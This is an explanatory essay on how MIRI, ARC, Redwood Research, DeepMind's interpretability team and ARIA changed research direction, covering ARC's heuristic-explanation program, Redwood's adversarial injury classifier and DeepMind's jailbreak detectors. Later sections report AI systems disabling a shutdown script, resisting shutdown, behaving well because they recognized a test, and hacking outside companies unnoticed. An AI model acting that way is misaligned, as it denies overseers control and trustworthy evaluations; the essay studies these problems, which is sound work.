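MIRI kept its agent foundations team after the failure of 2020, but not under its new strategy. Before announcing the team's departure in June 2024, MIRI considered giving it a different focus or keeping it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to this decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs.

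The announcement praised the team's work, and in a later discussion of MIRI's finances an employee, who was not speaking for the institute, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" whose ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. That assessment is far more favorable than the one of the 2017 directions, a difference that people who say "MIRI's research failed" often miss. MIRI's leaders ended work on the 2017 directions because it hadn't worked, but they ended this team's program, which had produced results, because they did not expect those results to matter soon enough.

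Two years later, several of the researchers started again at Resolution, which grew out of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would join him in continuing the work in the spirit of the old team. Resolution is also investing heavily in AI that can automate alignment research.

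Gillen agrees with MIRI about the deadline. He writes that this research is unlikely to be very useful if AI far beyond human ability arrives soon, and he generally considers it more important to delay or stop the race to build such AI. He is continuing anyway, because he sees value in slowly accumulating the knowledge that alignment needs and because AI might speed up the work. His team and MIRI's leaders have similar views about time and policy but have made different choices about research. His team has more faith in the approach, and theory is what its members do best.

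### What the policy work had produced by 2026

US law limits how much a charity like MIRI can spend on lobbying, so much of its work is informing people and giving technical advice. According to MIRI, its technical governance team answered requests for comments in 2024 from a US government agency on AI models that anyone can download, from the White House budget office on how the government buys AI, and from the United Nations on a draft report about governing AI. The team also commented on four senators' proposal for reducing extreme risks from AI. The EA Forum topic page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

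MIRI's most visible product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that became a bestseller in September 2025. In an anniversary post of the same title, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) report praise from people as different as the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026.

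By September 2026 MIRI had also started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and published memos for policymakers. One memo collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that suggest a willingness to cooperate on AI, which answers the common objection that China would never join a halt. Another explains how an internal OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry without human help.

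All of this is evidence of attention, and MIRI had said that public opinion needed to change before governments would act. But it had not obtained the international halt it wanted. MIRI predicted in 2024 that its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, so the lack of an agreement after three years doesn't show that the choice was wrong, though nobody can justify it by its results yet.

### How well each explanation fits

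The three moments at which MIRI set a new direction make a rough comparison possible.

| Year | MIRI's own research | Timelines | Prospects for policy | What MIRI did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Strong in some areas, weak in others | Shorter than before | No improvement reported | Started a new research program |
| 2020 | Main program largely failed | Short, but no new estimate | No improvement reported | Looked for other research |
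| 2023 | No program promising enough to lead | Shorter still for some staff | Much better than expected | Put policy and communication first |

MIRI turned to policy only when its prospects there improved. Shorter timelines led it to different research in 2017, and short timelines combined with a failed program led it to look for more research in 2020. The improved prospects therefore best explain why MIRI chose policy, and why it did so in 2023. But this conclusion rests on only three decisions, and the 2020 failure was still influencing MIRI when the prospects for policy improved.

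The opening created by the public's interest was probably not enough by itself. In the discussion of the 2024 update, a MIRI staff member wrote that without the premise that alignment would not be solved in time, "I'd indeed be much less gung-ho about government intervention." If the 2017 research directions had been succeeding, MIRI would have had a reason to welcome the public's interest and continue its research. Because those directions failed, its leaders had no research program they wanted to protect.

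Money does little to explain the timing, since MIRI had enough in 2021 and 2022 that it did not need to raise more.

The role of timelines is harder to judge, because MIRI almost always describes progress and time together. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster." The 2020 decision seems to have depended on timelines, since Soares still had hope in the theory and might well have tried to repair the project if he had expected AGI in forty years. By 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky would presumably have used those forty years to recommend human enhancement instead, while some of their more hopeful colleagues would have gone back to alignment research.

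## Did ARC give up on theory?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave up evaluations and kept working on theory, though people now often cite it as a theory group that turned to evaluations. Its evaluation team, which for a time was more famous than its theorists, left in 2023, and Christiano went to work for the US government.

### Two teams in one organization

The evaluation project had its own leader, Elizabeth (Beth) Barnes, and its own purpose, which was to explore whether safety standards could make it harder for companies to go ahead casually with dangerous models. METR explained on an early web page that ARC housed the project and Christiano advised it, but that the team was "largely siloed." David Matolcsi, who worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote that the theory and evaluation teams' work was completely separate and that they shared an organization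 only for convenience.

METR announced the planned separation on September 19, 2023, about eleven weeks before the team took its new name. An incubation period normally ends once a project can operate independently, so the separation is not evidence that ARC's theory had failed or that its timelines had shortened. Christiano stayed on for a while as an adviser and board member, but his METR staff profile, *Paul Christiano*, now lists him as unaffiliated.

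The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recruited researchers with a theoretical background for its theory team, in a hiring round that it paused in January 2024. It kept publishing mathematical work, including a paper on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a network. A visitor who spent two weeks there in late 2025 wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract.

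ARC expects to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to branch out. It is still small, and its *Full-time researchers* lists five people, including Christiano.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

ARC's theory has changed a good deal since 2021. ARC's first major problem was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. If developers reward the AI whenever the camera shows a diamond, it could learn either to protect the diamond or to put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI's internal calculations probably distinguish these cases, because it had to plan one or the other. But its owners can't find out just by asking, because they would have to grade its answers from the picture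 alone.

ARC therefore looked for a way to judge both an answer and the process that produced it. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault, but after tampering it shows the same picture for a different reason. If a program could identify why the model predicted during training that the camera would show a diamond, it could flag later cases where the same prediction had a different cause. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

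### Heuristic explanations

Such an alarm requires a definition of "why" that a computer can use. Mathematical proof is too strict, because nobody can expect to prove much about a network with billions of parameters. Most interpretability research produces explanations for people to read, and ARC doubts that people could ever read a complete one. ARC wants something between these, a mathematical argument that a computer can find and use, and that supports a good estimate without proving it. It calls this a heuristic explanation.

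Number theory has many arguments of this kind. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Around a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime. If a number's being prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it was prime, about one number in (ln N)² would begin a twin pair. Adding this up predicts about 6,200 pairs below one million, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low because it ignores that when a number is odd, the number two above it is also odd, and so more likely to be prime. Correcting for this, and for similar facts about division by 3, 5 and other primes, raises the prediction to about 8,250.

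ARC's researchers expect this to happen whenever a sensible first estimate turns out to be far off. They believe some structure always accounts for the gap, and that pointing it out will repair the estimate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle. ARC applies it to neural networks, which are also mathematical objects, although much messier than the primes.

### The matching sampling principle

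For several years, ARC had no standard for deciding when an explanation was good enough, but it adopted one in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from the obvious way to estimate a network's average output, which is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. According to the matching sampling principle, an estimate derived from the network's weights can be at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

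Estimating a network's average output by running it on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π not much longer than θ. Given θ and π, G should be at least as accurate as sampling and take no longer.

G must also be mechanistic. ARC has no exact definition of this word, but the main requirement is that G may not assume that unchecked inputs will behave like checked ones. Suppose a network reads 100 bits, the best available argument suggests an average output of 0, and G checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone estimating from this sample would conclude that the average is close to 1. G must output 100/2^100, which is almost 0, until someone supplies a structural argument for a higher estimate. A model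 that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere would also pass a hundred tests, which is a reason for the requirement even though it seems perverse.

ARC's first version of the principle had a loophole, because π could contain the answer. The current version closes it by giving G a question chosen at random from a large set, so π has to describe the network in a way that helps answer all of them. Another version requires that people can find π in practice. A program that monitors training must produce the explanation in about the time training takes. This could double the cost of training a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

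Only matching sampling would not be much of an achievement, since sampling is easy. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. For example, a catastrophe might require three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three failures could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

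### The random network result

ARC's clearest success is with the multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of weights, then applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) gave these networks random weights and estimated their average output without running any inputs through them.

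Their method tracks statistics instead of individual inputs. The researchers chose the average and spread of the inputs, so they know both exactly. From these and the first layer's weights, the method estimates the averages and correlations of that layer's outputs, then uses those to estimate the next layer's, and so on. The simple function in each layer makes the distribution of the numbers less like a bell curve, so the method also tracks higher-order cumulants, which are statistics that measure this distortion. Tracking more of them usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

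The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, which is how many numbers each layer handles. The proof covers networks that apply polynomial functions in their layers. The team's experiments used networks of width 256 with a more common function, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the versions that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

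The team also tested the method on rare events, which matter most for safety. It made the network output 1 when a certain value passed a high threshold, and 0 otherwise. A sample of 5,695 inputs probably contains no examples of something that happens once in 500,000 times, so it is almost useless for estimating that probability. With about the same computation, the new method estimated the probability of events that rare with a relative error of under 30%.

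Finally, Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because the method has good guarantees only for random weights, and the weights stop being random once training begins.

This result does not explain any behavior that worries people, because a random network has no skills or goals. But it does answer one objection to the program, that a neural network is too large and irregular for any analysis to beat running it.

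### What ARC cannot yet do

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes how the parts of ARC's research should work together. A program would monitor a model's training and record each structure as it forms. An estimator would use these records to calculate how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that rate, without needing to observe a catastrophe first.

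The first part is mostly missing. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag." His best guess is that structure is a kind of compression. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very large number of weights, but a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning procedure could recreate them, given the same random numbers. A short program like this might be what an estimator needs.

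It may also be impossible to find the structure by looking only at a finished network. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only what the program does. If training could hide a model's reasoning in a similar way, no analysis of the final weights would be sure to find it. ARC therefore plans to watch the structure as it forms during training.

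ARC has made partial progress on networks with a single hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. But in the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He mentioned AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny networks that perform tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One has 432 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions.

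Real data is another gap, because nobody can calculate from a chatbot's weights how many of its users will ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts by sampling, because nothing has shaped them to mislead anyone, whereas training may have shaped a model's weights to do so. The estimator would therefore learn about the world from examples and about the model from its weights. Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on this, but that in a few months it went from no approach to a list of well-defined technical questions.

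Anomaly detection, the original answer to the diamond problem, is in the worst state and is mostly on hold. Winer can't say even roughly how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either, although some of his colleagues remain optimistic. Christiano has some ideas about how to refer to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the cameras show, but he calls them far from a complete story.

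He expects estimates to be useful even without that. Suppose a chess program secretly decides to lose certain games. ARC's methods would never report that the program wasn't trying, but they would estimate a lower chance of winning in those games, because a good explanation of why the program wins has to include whatever makes it try. Similarly, someone could use the methods to estimate how likely an investigation of a particular incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a model begins to take over. This would not catch a takeover so complete that even an investigation would miss it.

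### Matolcsi's critique and the replies

Matolcsi left the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because he no longer believed in its program. He published his reasons in 2025 with ARC's support, and ARC pointed its readers to them. He gave the ambitious version of the program roughly a 0% chance of success, though he thought it might produce some useful technique along the way. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with the mathematicians laying bricks in Liverpool and the philosophers laying the road in New York.

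He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama." The reason is in American history, but the model has learned only that one word tends to follow the other. An explanation of the model has to take some facts like this as given. But if it can also take as given that "the model behaves well when we ask it to," it offers no protection against a model that is only pretending to.

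Searching for deeper explanations of everything would not work either. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A program rewarded for deep explanations could use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, and have nothing left to check whether the model was deceptive. ARC had no method for directing the search toward the explanations that mattered.

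Matolcsi also doubted the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture is that a certain kind of square grid of 1s and −1s exists in every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. The principle committed ARC to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone had missed a simple reason for it. Matolcsi thought this was an awkward basis for an alignment program.

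One of Matolcsi's former colleagues replied that the best case for the research rested on a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that works on neural networks, because such a theory would surely be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this theory would face the problem of brute facts. After thinking it over, the colleague largely agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, but still expected it to become easier once ARC had working explanations to study.

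Christiano replied in 2026, after his return, that ARC's position had changed. ARC now tries to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out many games. Only facts about outside data can remain unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that suffice. It would accept something as simple as "Obama follows Barack" without explanation, but not "This model always behaves well," which is about as complicated as the model itself.

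He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which parts of a model to explain. A single explanation, about as large as the model, should cover all the structure the model learned, and the estimator can work out unimportant details by using more computation. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in depth.

These replies make the program clearer and easier to prove wrong, but they do not show that it works. According to Winer, most of the technical progress came after the critique, once the matching sampling principle had given ARC concrete problems to solve. ARC has since solved versions of the problem for several kinds of random mathematical object and opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But random networks contain no learned structure, so this progress does little to answer Matolcsi's main objection. He had said he would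 be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks, which ARC has not yet produced.

### Christiano's return

Much of Christiano's work in government was technical rather than policy work. According to his home page, he was technical lead at the US AI Safety Institute and at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he worked there on evaluating frontier models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. ARC continued its theoretical work in the meantime.

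He announced his return as executive director in the second half of 2026. In the announcement, he treats GPT-5.6 as a current model, and METR published its pre-release evaluation of that model on June 26. He had already rejoined the research to some extent, as a joint senior author of the May paper on random networks. He still works for the government one day a week, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By early September he had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. Because of that role, he takes no part in the government's model evaluations or in anything at the center that concerns OpenAI.

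He begins his case for returning by estimating a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Those methods include adjusting how models are trained, monitoring them, and testing them for misalignment. He thinks they could all fail together, because sufficiently capable models may learn to do whatever earns reward no matter how developers set up the training, and people may become unable to recognize harmful actions even when someone points them out. He considers ARC the most promising single backup plan.

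He gives ARC a 10% chance of reaching its ambitious goals, which would require finding explanations of trained models automatically, including models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He is very confident that the explanations exist, but thinks it more likely than not that finding them is much harder than training the network. Still, mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes that computers can likewise explain what computers have learned.

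Altogether, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If he is right, that is a large effect for a handful of people. He also thinks that if the program is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### The objection that existing methods already fail

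One commenter found the 20–30% figure confusing. Christiano had written that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. The commenter argued that, if so, existing methods have already failed, and there is no chance they will "scale" to something more powerful.

Christiano answered that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. Today's systems take unintended actions, but he does not expect them to take over, and he thinks developers could push existing methods much harder than they do. He called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. He wrote that it is fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but an AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. In that case, better engineering would do more good than a new theory.

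The commenter was not persuaded, and wrote that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely associated with good behavior. The commenter added that supervision was so poor that models hacked several outside companies for weeks before anyone noticed. Christiano replied that he counts such training as an existing technique and probably gives it a better chance of helping than the commenter does.

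This disagreement is partly about words, but part of it affects the case for ARC. If the commenter is right, a backup plan is more urgent than Christiano's figure suggests, though that would not make ARC's plan any more likely to work.

### What the return implies

Christiano's choice is evidence that a short deadline doesn't necessarily drive people out of theory. In the earlier example, an organization left research for policy when its chance of solving alignment fell from 39% to 20%. Christiano has returned to theory at 10%. He can do this without contradiction because the decision also depends on his alternatives, and he thinks very few of them compete with ARC. He also argues that any extra time others secure will be more useful if the thinking has already begun.

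A research program that may show within one year whether it works is a relatively small risk for someone with short timelines, even if it will probably fail. Shorter timelines may therefore lead researchers to choose theories they can test soon rather than give up on theory.

Christiano's return also counts against the view that ambitious alignment theory has simply failed, since he started this program and still thinks it worth leading after five years without a solution. But he gives it only a 10% chance of succeeding in time, even after what ARC described as its fastest progress in years. Matolcsi's impression in 2025 was that people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. Christiano's estimate is at the bottom of that range, perhaps because the problem has come to look harder, the deadline has come closer, or he is defining success more strictly. Because the estimate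 covers both whether the program succeeds and whether it does so in time, it doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

One founder's choice is weak evidence about theory in general. ARC studies real networks, so we can infer little from its prospects about MIRI's work on idealized agents. Christiano also designed much of the program himself, and people tend to overrate their own ideas. He has committed to making it his main work for only six months, and says he may do more advising again afterward.

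Matolcsi left because he thought the program would not work. By the time he published his critique, he was working at the European AI Office, the European Union's regulator for advanced AI models. Christiano, who had worked on the same program, returned because he thought it might work. Neither explained his move by a new estimate of when AGI would arrive.

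## What do changes that did not lead to policy work show?

Redwood Research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, ARIA and Apollo Research all changed direction without making policy their main work. If failed research or a shortage of time were enough to move an organization into policy, at least some of them should have made that change. All four explained their decisions publicly, and Redwood and DeepMind published the experiments that disappointed them.

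### Redwood's injury filter

Paul Christiano proposed the idea for Redwood's first project on adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on those inputs. Redwood wanted a system that would continue stories without ever describing an injury to a character. The injuries represented a catastrophe that a future AI must not cause even once.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a cutoff, the system discarded the sentence and generated another. Redwood chose injuries partly because no computer program can reliably check for them, so people had to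 label the examples, as they probably would for a real catastrophe.

The team attacked its classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. Contractors first wrote stories that contained an injury but got a low score. GPT-3 then paraphrased these stories. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added about 19,000 examples to the training data.

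The finished system rejected any sentence with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of injury. This removed roughly a quarter of the harmless sentences, but human raters liked its output about as much as the unfiltered model's. The team then tested the classifier on 100,033 ordinary examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. It missed 2, as did the version without adversarial training. The strict cutoff had produced the reliability, and adversarial training had added nothing that the team could measure.

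Adversarial training slowed the contractors who were trying to fool the classifier. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. A determined person could still fool the final classifier in less than an hour.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* why both kinds of test matter. A deceptive AI might behave well until it saw a clear sign that training was over, and deliberate attacks imitate that situation. Or it might misbehave at random, too rarely for anyone to see it in testing but often enough that it would eventually happen in wide use. Ziegler had hoped for "many nines" of reliability, as in 99.999%, and found the results a little disappointing.

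Even if Redwood had built a much better classifier, it would have been hard to show that it was better. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million cases, a team needs to test it on about three million cases without a single failure. Redwood's whole test set was a thirtieth of that size, and people had labeled every example at least twice. ARC later tried to avoid the same problem by working on ways to estimate the probability of rare events without sampling.

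The team judged the project more harshly after the paper came out. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* described a new example in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. A team member had built it with the rewriting tool in about 40 minutes, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood wrote that it "fell well short" of its target and that it regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

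### Was it the execution or the problem?

Redwood Research also wrote that it had not demonstrated a negative result, because its own mistakes could explain the outcome. Another team could fix all of these mistakes without any new idea. Redwood told its contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. The team updated the model only once while collecting examples with the tool, which let contractors repeat the same tricks. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples it got. At an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted attacks as safe.

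The choice of task was a deeper mistake. In one example that fooled the original classifier, a character insists that nothing is wrong with his hand, and a friend answers that it's his only one. A small model can miss the injury because it doesn't understand the joke. A larger model would catch more such cases, but that would teach researchers little about alignment. A model can misunderstand a sentence while doing what its developers trained it to do. Redwood worries about catastrophes that take skill to cause, such as an AI hacking the data center it runs in and feeding the operators false readings. It concluded that it should study tasks in which a model can fail only if it is competent.

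One problem would remain even with a better task and better execution. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to flag the style of the attacks without becoming more reliable on other inputs. Redwood expected the same problem with far more capable AI whenever the attacks were too weak to fool the model. More frequent retraining might help, because it would force attackers to write examples that look ordinary. Nobody knows whether people could keep writing such examples against an AI more capable than themselves.

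The experiment is therefore good evidence that one attempt failed, but only weak evidence that adversarial training cannot work. Redwood drew much the same conclusion. It still considered adversarial training one of the most promising approaches and planned to continue on simpler tasks that a program could check automatically. It gave no sign that a shortage of time had influenced its plans.

Redwood's main subject later became AI control, meaning safeguards against the model itself. Disappointment with the injury project cannot fully explain that move, because Redwood had already chosen to carry on after it.

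### DeepMind's sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a more informative test, because it compared its favored method with a simple alternative. The team spent much of 2024 on this method, the sparse autoencoder. A language model converts each piece of text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, which people can't interpret just by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few features, chosen from a collection that can exceed 100,000. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to one recognizable concept, such as danger or profanity.

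Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so Nanda's team had nothing to compare the features with. For months the team worked instead on technical scores, such as how accurately the sum of features reproduced the original activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he did not think he had learned much in the first half of 2024, although the team had been improving those scores.

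In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported using autoencoders to detect prompts in which a user seeks help with something harmful. The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The team expected the probe to do well on prompts like its training examples but worse on unfamiliar ones, because it could rely on any accidental pattern in thousands of activations. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful autoencoder features to be less prone to this problem.

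The team trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the test used jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. The test also included harmless tasks that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The result was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones.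 Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason seems to be that autoencoders discard some of the information in the model's activations that is needed to recognize harmful intent in new disguises. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. These probes scored less than 0.003 lower than probes trained on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.039 to 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones.

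Autoencoders helped the team find a flaw in an early version of the test, a benefit that the scores don't reflect. A feature for question marks separated the two sets of prompts surprisingly well because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences, which probably helped the linear probe too, since it might otherwise have learned them.

### How much the autoencoder results prove

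Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but not enough by themselves to justify a change of direction. They gave more weight to the pattern across several studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting flaws in a dataset. Two of its five authors, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent.

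In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unknown concepts by creating artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This result came too late to influence DeepMind's decision, but it makes the decision look better.

None of this shows that the method can't be fixed. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons for their result. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have lost. Or the autoencoders may have been bad at finding concepts that were there, which better training could fix. By the end, the team was unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should have won. It stopped prioritizing the research mainly because it thought a method that had received so much effort should have produced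 some clear successes by then. It still expected to use autoencoders to explore puzzling behavior.

The results also say little about ARC, whose explanations are not meant for people to read.

### DeepMind's more modest goals

In December 2025 the team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the change with an example from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that suggested a test and on one that suggested a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%.

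Redwood suspected the same difficulty in its classifier, but this time it appeared in a model that people were about to release. The result also impressed the DeepMind team because the remedy was so crude. It worked without anyone understanding most of what was happening inside the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the single pair of prompts. The team acknowledges that the subtraction might have caused some of the misbehavior, but doesn't think it did.

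The team used an even simpler method in its own investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the model's written reasoning instead of analyzing its activations. The researchers gave the model a series of math problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resist shutdown even with that instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

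The DeepMind team has been unusually direct about what it would do with more time. It thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years, and it especially values work that would produce results by then. But it would still want frequent practical tests if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes research progresses more slowly without them over any period. By the team's own account, disappointment was enough to change how it works, and the short timeline made the change more urgent.

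The team asks itself whether it is just giving up, and answers "Maybe?" It has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. It thinks its researchers can do more good with something else, but it can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would be achievable with enough time and investment, so it is not calling the problem intractable in principle.

One critic replied that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how people would use their theories, and that a rule requiring research to be useful within ten years would have served them badly. The team accepts that curiosity may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to research driven by it. They think the field already has more of this research than it needs because researchers enjoy it. This is a judgment about where one more person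 would be useful, which experiments with autoencoders cannot settle.

### ARIA's cancelled award

ARIA's decision did not follow any failed test. Its Safeguarded AI programme began with the idea of a gatekeeper, which would let an AI act only if there was mathematical evidence that the action met an agreed safety standard. The programme needed tools to produce this evidence, and ARIA also planned to fund specialised AI that could use them.

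For the second task, ARIA offered a single grant of £18 million for a nonprofit with strong security and governance, with applications due on October 1, 2025. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had already planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals.

In an interview ARIA published on November 28, Dalrymple described how the selection ended. He had mentioned to two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realized they could stop so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

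His reason was that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Each of the four or five models released over the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations. A single surprising release would not have been enough to change his mind.

Dalrymple thought that AI companies would soon provide much of the same thing without ARIA's money, not that an applicant would fail. Faster AI can therefore remove most of the value of a sound and feasible project, whereas in the simple model of time and difficulty it lowers the chance that the project will finish in time. Suppose the specialised AI is worth 100 points to the programme, but there is an 80% chance that general models will soon do the job equally well. Even a team that was certain to succeed would then add only 20 points on average.

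The proposals may also have been disappointing, but outsiders have not seen them and can't check. Since ARIA never awarded the grant, there is no evidence about whether the specialised AI would have worked.

### Tools, cybersecurity and lower hopes for agreement

Shorter timelines also influenced how ARIA used the money. Dalrymple wanted results sooner, and he expected faster feedback from software than from physical systems. His leading idea was a firewall that engineers could mathematically prove correct. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires but now often send their data over the internet, where more and more people can use AI to attack them.

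By May 2026 this had become a new plan, which Ammann, the programme's director, set out in *Safeguarded AI*. The £18 million went to the mathematical tools, and the first applications would be in cybersecurity. Engineers already knew that such proofs could work. In an earlier American project, software with such proofs had withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But writing the proofs by hand had been far too slow for large systems, and Ammann hopes AI can make it much faster.

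People would not have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a small, separate program can check every step. They would still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want, and part of the money is for helping them do that. The plan also depends partly on alignment, since an unreliable AI would be less useful for this work even with a perfect checker. Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

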